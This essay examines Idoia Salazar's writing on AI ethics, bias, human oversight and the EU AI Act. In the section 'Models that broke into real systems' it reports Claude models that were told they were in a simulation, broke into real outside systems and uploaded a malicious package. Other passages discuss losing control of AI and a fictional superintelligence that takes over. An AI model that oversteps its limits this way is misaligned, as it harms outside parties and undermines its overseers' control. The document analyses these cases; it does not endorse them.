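People and AI systems make different mistakes, so combining their answers can improve accuracy. If three diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three make the same errors, the vote is still right only 80% of the time. A person who makes different errors can therefore help even a more accurate machine, if the method of combining their answers takes advantage of the difference. Asking a doctor to approve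 the machine's answer is different from combining separate opinions, because seeing that answer may influence the doctor's own.

The result is a limited guide to what would happen in hospitals. A written case comes with the relevant information already selected, and a wrong answer harms nobody. A group of several doctors and several models also costs more than a single doctor or model, so a hospital trying to save money may not want it. Researchers can score a diagnosis against a known answer, but many legal decisions have no such answer. A judge who decides which parent a child should live with must weigh interests that people value differently, and no later test reveals the correct answer.

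The argument from accountability doesn't depend on such a score. A defendant or patient may be entitled to a decision from someone who can give reasons, hear objections and be held responsible for mistakes. This could justify legal duties of human oversight even where the machine alone is more accurate.

Oversight of that kind would reduce accuracy, though. In the illustration above, keeping the doctor means two fewer correct diagnoses in every hundred, and a defender of shared decisions has to argue that accountability is worth that loss. This would be hard to justify for routine scans, where patients mostly want the right answer, and easier for a prison sentence. Accountability does not always require a person in each decision either, since a hospital can answer for a machine it has chosen and tested, as it does for its other equipment. A person who does take part needs the time, information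 and authority to change the result, because a doctor who signs whatever the machine recommends adds little accuracy and mainly gives the hospital someone to blame.

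## Who is responsible for machines, and can people stay in control?

A hospital can fairly blame a doctor for a machine's mistake only if the doctor could have prevented it. Salazar's account of machine ethics gives people both that power and the responsibility. *¿Necesitan tener ética los robots?* ("Do Robots Need to Have Ethics?"), a 2021 article by Salazar and the computer scientist Juan José Escribano Otero, defines ethics as a conscious act that leads to a good or bad choice. It argues that machines have no ethics because they have no consciousness, "at least for now". Programmers must therefore set the limits when they choose and check the data, when they choose or design the model, and when they look at the result. The article adds that while machines may lack *consciencia* (consciousness), people show plenty of *inconsciencia* (thoughtlessness) when they fail to check their data.

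The conclusion is stronger than the premise. Engineers are responsible for the bridges they build, and explaining why doesn't require a theory of consciousness. But a program can consistently favour men over women, or speed over caution, without being conscious. So even if machines have no ethics in Salazar's sense, someone still has to find out how they tend to behave.

*El algoritmo y yo*, Salazar's second book with Richard Benjamins, shows with a good example how human values get into a program. A data scientist who trains a diagnostic system usually tries to minimise both false alarms and missed cases. Salazar and Benjamins point out that this makes sense only if the two errors do equal harm. With COVID-19, a false alarm confines a healthy family for a while, but someone whose infection is missed can infect many others.

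If missing an infected person is ten times as bad as isolating a healthy one, it is worth isolating anyone whose chance of infection is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. The program can calculate the threshold once a person has decided how much worse one error is than the other.

Salazar and Escribano Otero want people to make such choices before they build a system. They say robot judges and autonomous war machines can exist, but people must decide whether the technology should keep developing in that direction. Salazar had made the same point in her essay for OdiseIA's launch. The 2021 article adds that this choice is fairly new, because technical limits normally stop people from using a technology to its full potential.

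Salazar and Escribano Otero warn that people will "very possibly" lose control of AI if they follow their old inertia and extract all of its potential. This is a surprisingly strong warning for an article that compares the AI of its day to a wax candle beside a halogen bulb. They describe the singularity as a prediction some experts make, in which machines escape control and leave people with few options. They propose treating even the most advanced systems as tools and thinking through the consequences before using them. That is difficult for competing companies, since each may agree that the industry should slow down and still see no reason to do so alone.

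The practical part of the article is a list of five measures that, according to Salazar and Escribano Otero, nearly all international codes of AI ethics recommend:

- **Transparency:** outsiders can audit the algorithm and the process.
- **Explainability and traceability:** people can retrace how the system reached a decision.
- **Removal of bias:** people can detect decisions that rest on unacceptable characteristics unrelated to the problem.
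- **The human being at the centre:** where a decision could significantly affect someone's life, a person can step in and change the result.
- **Privacy and security by design:** developers protect sensitive data.

The third measure is meant to remove bias but only requires detecting it, which isn't enough. Amazon learned this from a hiring program.

### What Amazon's program learned

Salazar and Escribano Otero distinguish two ways in which bias gets into data. The first is an unrepresentative sample. A developer who collects faces through Google to train a program that recognises emotions will get very few from China, which has almost a fifth of the world's people but blocks Google. Collecting more faces from the same source won't help. The developer has to find a representative sample or admit that the program is only for the population sampled.

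The second is harder to prevent because the data may be an accurate record of prejudiced decisions. Amazon trained its recruiting program on the people it had hired over the previous ten years, and the program learned to favour men. Salazar and Escribano Otero say the algorithm "deduced" discriminatory behaviour from the company's own recruitment and wasn't really sexist itself.

Such a program doesn't need to be given an applicant's sex. Suppose 400 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and recruiters hire 80 of the men (20%) but only 10 of the women (10%). Some of the women's CVs mention a women's chess club, and recruiters hire these applicants at the same 10% rate. Even if every applicant's sex is deleted from the data, a program that learns to predict past hiring will mark down CVs that mention the club, because those applicants were hired at half the men's rate.

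Reuters, which broke the Amazon story in October 2018, reported something very similar. The program marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon's engineers made it neutral to particular terms, but they couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and the company eventually abandoned the project.

The case supports Salazar's view that the fault came from people, who made the hiring decisions, chose them as training data and built the program to imitate them. It gives less support to the idea that checking data in advance is enough, because the engineers also had to check how the finished program behaved and still couldn't guarantee a fair result.

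Another example in the 2021 article shows how to do this kind of check. A laboratory called Bikolabs gave commercial image-recognition programs pairs of pictures, one of a man and one of a woman in similar situations. The programs labeled the object in the man's hand a drill and a similar object in the woman's hand a hairdryer. The laboratory found the bias by changing one thing at a time and comparing the answers, so it didn't need the training data.

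### Models that broke into real systems

Amazon's program imitated past hiring, as its developers had trained it to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, describes behaviour that the developers did not intend. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could attack computer systems and told them they were in a simulation. But a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and in four incidents they broke into real outside systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

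Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the developers wanted. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in the four cases.

Much of this fits Salazar's account. People chose to test hacking, gave the models false information and set up the connection badly. A better check of the network would have prevented the damage, regardless of the models' tendencies. The models were also working on the tasks they had been given, so the incidents don't show machines trying to escape human control.

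But the human mistakes don't explain everything, because the models saw signs of a real company's systems and carried on. A security consultant who had been told that the exercise was a simulation ought to stop and ask after seeing such signs. No engineer had decided that the models should be reckless, and nobody could have found the recklessness by checking the data for prejudice, as one might with Amazon's hiring records.

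A company can therefore be responsible for a system without being able to predict or control it. Anthropic is responsible for what its models did, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite that nobody expected. That part of Salazar's view holds up well. Her five measures would help investigators after an incident, but they would help during one only if a person noticed in time.

### Should machines have good tendencies of their own?

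The opposing view is that developers must shape and check a system's own dispositions, as well as its data and uses. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen made a version of this argument in *Moral Machines* (2008). They say a machine has only "operational morality" when its ethics lie entirely with its designers and users, which is close to Salazar's position. Machines with "functional morality" can themselves recognise and respond to ethical considerations, without needing to be conscious. Wallach and Allen think machines will need this ability as they act in more situations that their designers can't foresee.

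A machine's disposition can also help people stay in control. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed mathematically that a machine has a reason to let people stop it if it is uncertain what they want and treats their decisions as evidence. Suppose an AI assistant is considering swapping its user's hotel for a cheaper one. It estimates an 80% chance that the user would approve, a gain of 10, and a 20% chance that the user would object, a loss of 30. If it acts at once, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If it asks first, the user blocks the bad swap and the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

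An assistant that was certain of the user's wishes would gain nothing by asking. The result doesn't guarantee safety, because it also assumes that the user judges correctly and that asking has no drawbacks. It does show that "who set the limits?" is too narrow a question, because two assistants with the same formal limits can differ in how readily they accept correction.

Salazar leaves more room for this view than her definition of ethics suggests. In the 2019 essay she proposed teaching AI our ethics, provided we can boast of having any, and thought the machine might one day give us useful advice. The 2021 article goes further and expresses the hope that, if people do lose control, they will first have instilled in machines "the ethics of good men". Yet it ends with a call for the ethics of human beings, "not of robots". If a machine's dispositions would matter that much after people lost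 control, developers should work on them well before then.

The best reply open to Salazar is that somebody has to decide which dispositions are good. In October 2026 OdiseIA (2026) announced OdiseIA4Human, an international movement with Salazar as its spokesperson. It puts "human–human alignment" first, meaning that people need to agree on which values to protect, what limits to set and what future they want before they ask technology to align with their values. A company that trains its model to be "good" is choosing among values its users disagree about, and the model's good behavior can't settle that disagreement.

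The reply works less well for Anthropic's incidents. People, including those at Anthropic, already agreed that software shouldn't break into strangers' computers, but it was difficult to get the models to behave accordingly. OdiseIA also wants human values and oversight built into the design, so Salazar could accept most of the opposing view without giving up her own. She would have to count a system's dispositions among the things that people choose, test and answer for.

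### What European law requires

The European Union has turned one of the five measures, human intervention, into a legal duty. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some systems and places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" ones. These include programs that select job applicants, assess students or help judges. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

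Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Salazar raised the same worry when Sales (2023) interviewed her for *Desafíos y oportunidades de la IA*. She called human oversight one of the main ethical challenges, because AI can act autonomously and people always tend to trust it too much. She wanted technical measures as well as human supervision, above all where AI could affect fundamental rights. In the same feature, Jordi Torres, a computing professor, asked whether the creator of an algorithm or its user should be responsible when it fails.

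The AI Act requires the provider to make oversight possible and the organisation that uses the system to assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is more demanding than Salazar's fourth measure, which requires only that a person can change the result. But in most cases the Act doesn't require anyone to approve each decision.

The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts. A company with a program like Amazon's therefore has no oversight duty under Article 14 yet, but the EU's data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect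 a person.

The Act also reflects the opposing view. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The preamble lists problems of control and "alignment with human intent" among those risks. European law thus requires checks on the model and human oversight of its use, and Anthropic's incidents suggest that both are needed.

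### From recommendations to assistants

Salazar's later books show how her idea of losing control has changed. In *El mito del algoritmo* (2020), Benjamins and Salazar describe a future in which machines rule and redesign themselves. They call it a myth that is not necessarily false or impossible, but not true or plausible either. This position is unclear, and it fits poorly with the back cover's promise to dismantle unfounded fears.

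They are clearer about how people might lose control. People could come to trust machines so much that they delegate every part of their daily routine. The book's closing story describes another way. Sybil, a conscious superintelligence of the late twenty-first century, has gained supremacy over people and believes it is saving them from extinction. Sybil could have ethics by the 2021 article's definition, and it means well, but people have still lost control. The story works better as an argument against relying on a machine's good intentions alone than as a prediction.

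In the closing advice of *El algoritmo y yo*, Salazar and Benjamins compare making decisions to physical exercise. They argue that people's muscles weakened when machines took over physical work, and that phones later took over remembering numbers. They warn that people may become "very easy to dominate" if algorithms make too many of their decisions. They predict "gyms of the mind" where people will practise reasoning.

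Salazar and Benjamins also insist that an algorithm's recommendation is only an option. They write that the final responsibility is always the user's, with "always" in capitals and "at least for now" in brackets. Salazar's 2019 essay made engineers responsible for supervising the data, and the 2021 article made the programmer responsible for setting limits. These duties can coexist with the user's, but "always" is too strong. As Salazar and Benjamins point out in the same book, even an algorithm that adapts to its users belongs to the company that provides it. A patient can question a diagnosis, as they recommend, but can't inspect or correct the system behind it.

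The assistants in *Ya están aquí*, Salazar's book of November 2026, leave the user even less to decide. According to the publisher, people will wake up to find that an assistant has reorganised their diary, answered messages and prepared decisions in their name. Companies and governments already use such assistants, and the publisher expects them to reach everyone soon. The book considers the dependence this convenience may create, and what people can delegate while keeping their autonomy.

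The rule in *El algoritmo y yo* is weaker when a machine acts than when it only advises. A user decides whether to follow a recommendation before anything happens, but may learn that an assistant has replied to an invitation only after the reply is sent. Checking every message would restore control but remove most of the convenience. A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant handle small matters and require approval for large ones. The assistant must then recognise which ones are large, so its dispositions are more important than those of a program that recommends films.

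Affection for a machine can make people less willing to check it. In December 2026, *Idoia Salazar, directora del Observatorio de la IA* (Baena, 2026) reported Salazar's advice not to confuse a model's simulated empathy with emotion. She had been interested in this for years. *El mito del algoritmo* describes Sophia, a robot whose face can display more than 60 kinds of feeling, and asks whether a robot could love. Salazar later used almost the same question as the title of an article in *Inteligencia artificial*, a magazine issue by Fernández Fernández, Benjamins and colleagues.

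Salazar has not become more hostile to the technology. *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA): La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si no aprovecha la IA* (Casado, September 2026) reports her view that the world can't deal with problems such as climate change and health crises without the best technologies. The 2020 book already had a whole chapter on what data and AI can do in epidemics and natural disasters.

Since 2019 Salazar has held that people must supply the ethics, decide what machines should do and learn enough to use them well. She now puts less emphasis on prejudice against robots and more on excessive trust in AI, and she relies more on law. She works with Spain's AI supervision agency and on the government's regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI systems under the regulator's guidance. The machines themselves have changed most. In 2021 she wanted people to see even the most advanced AI as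 a tool, but the publisher of her latest book says that AI is ceasing to be one.
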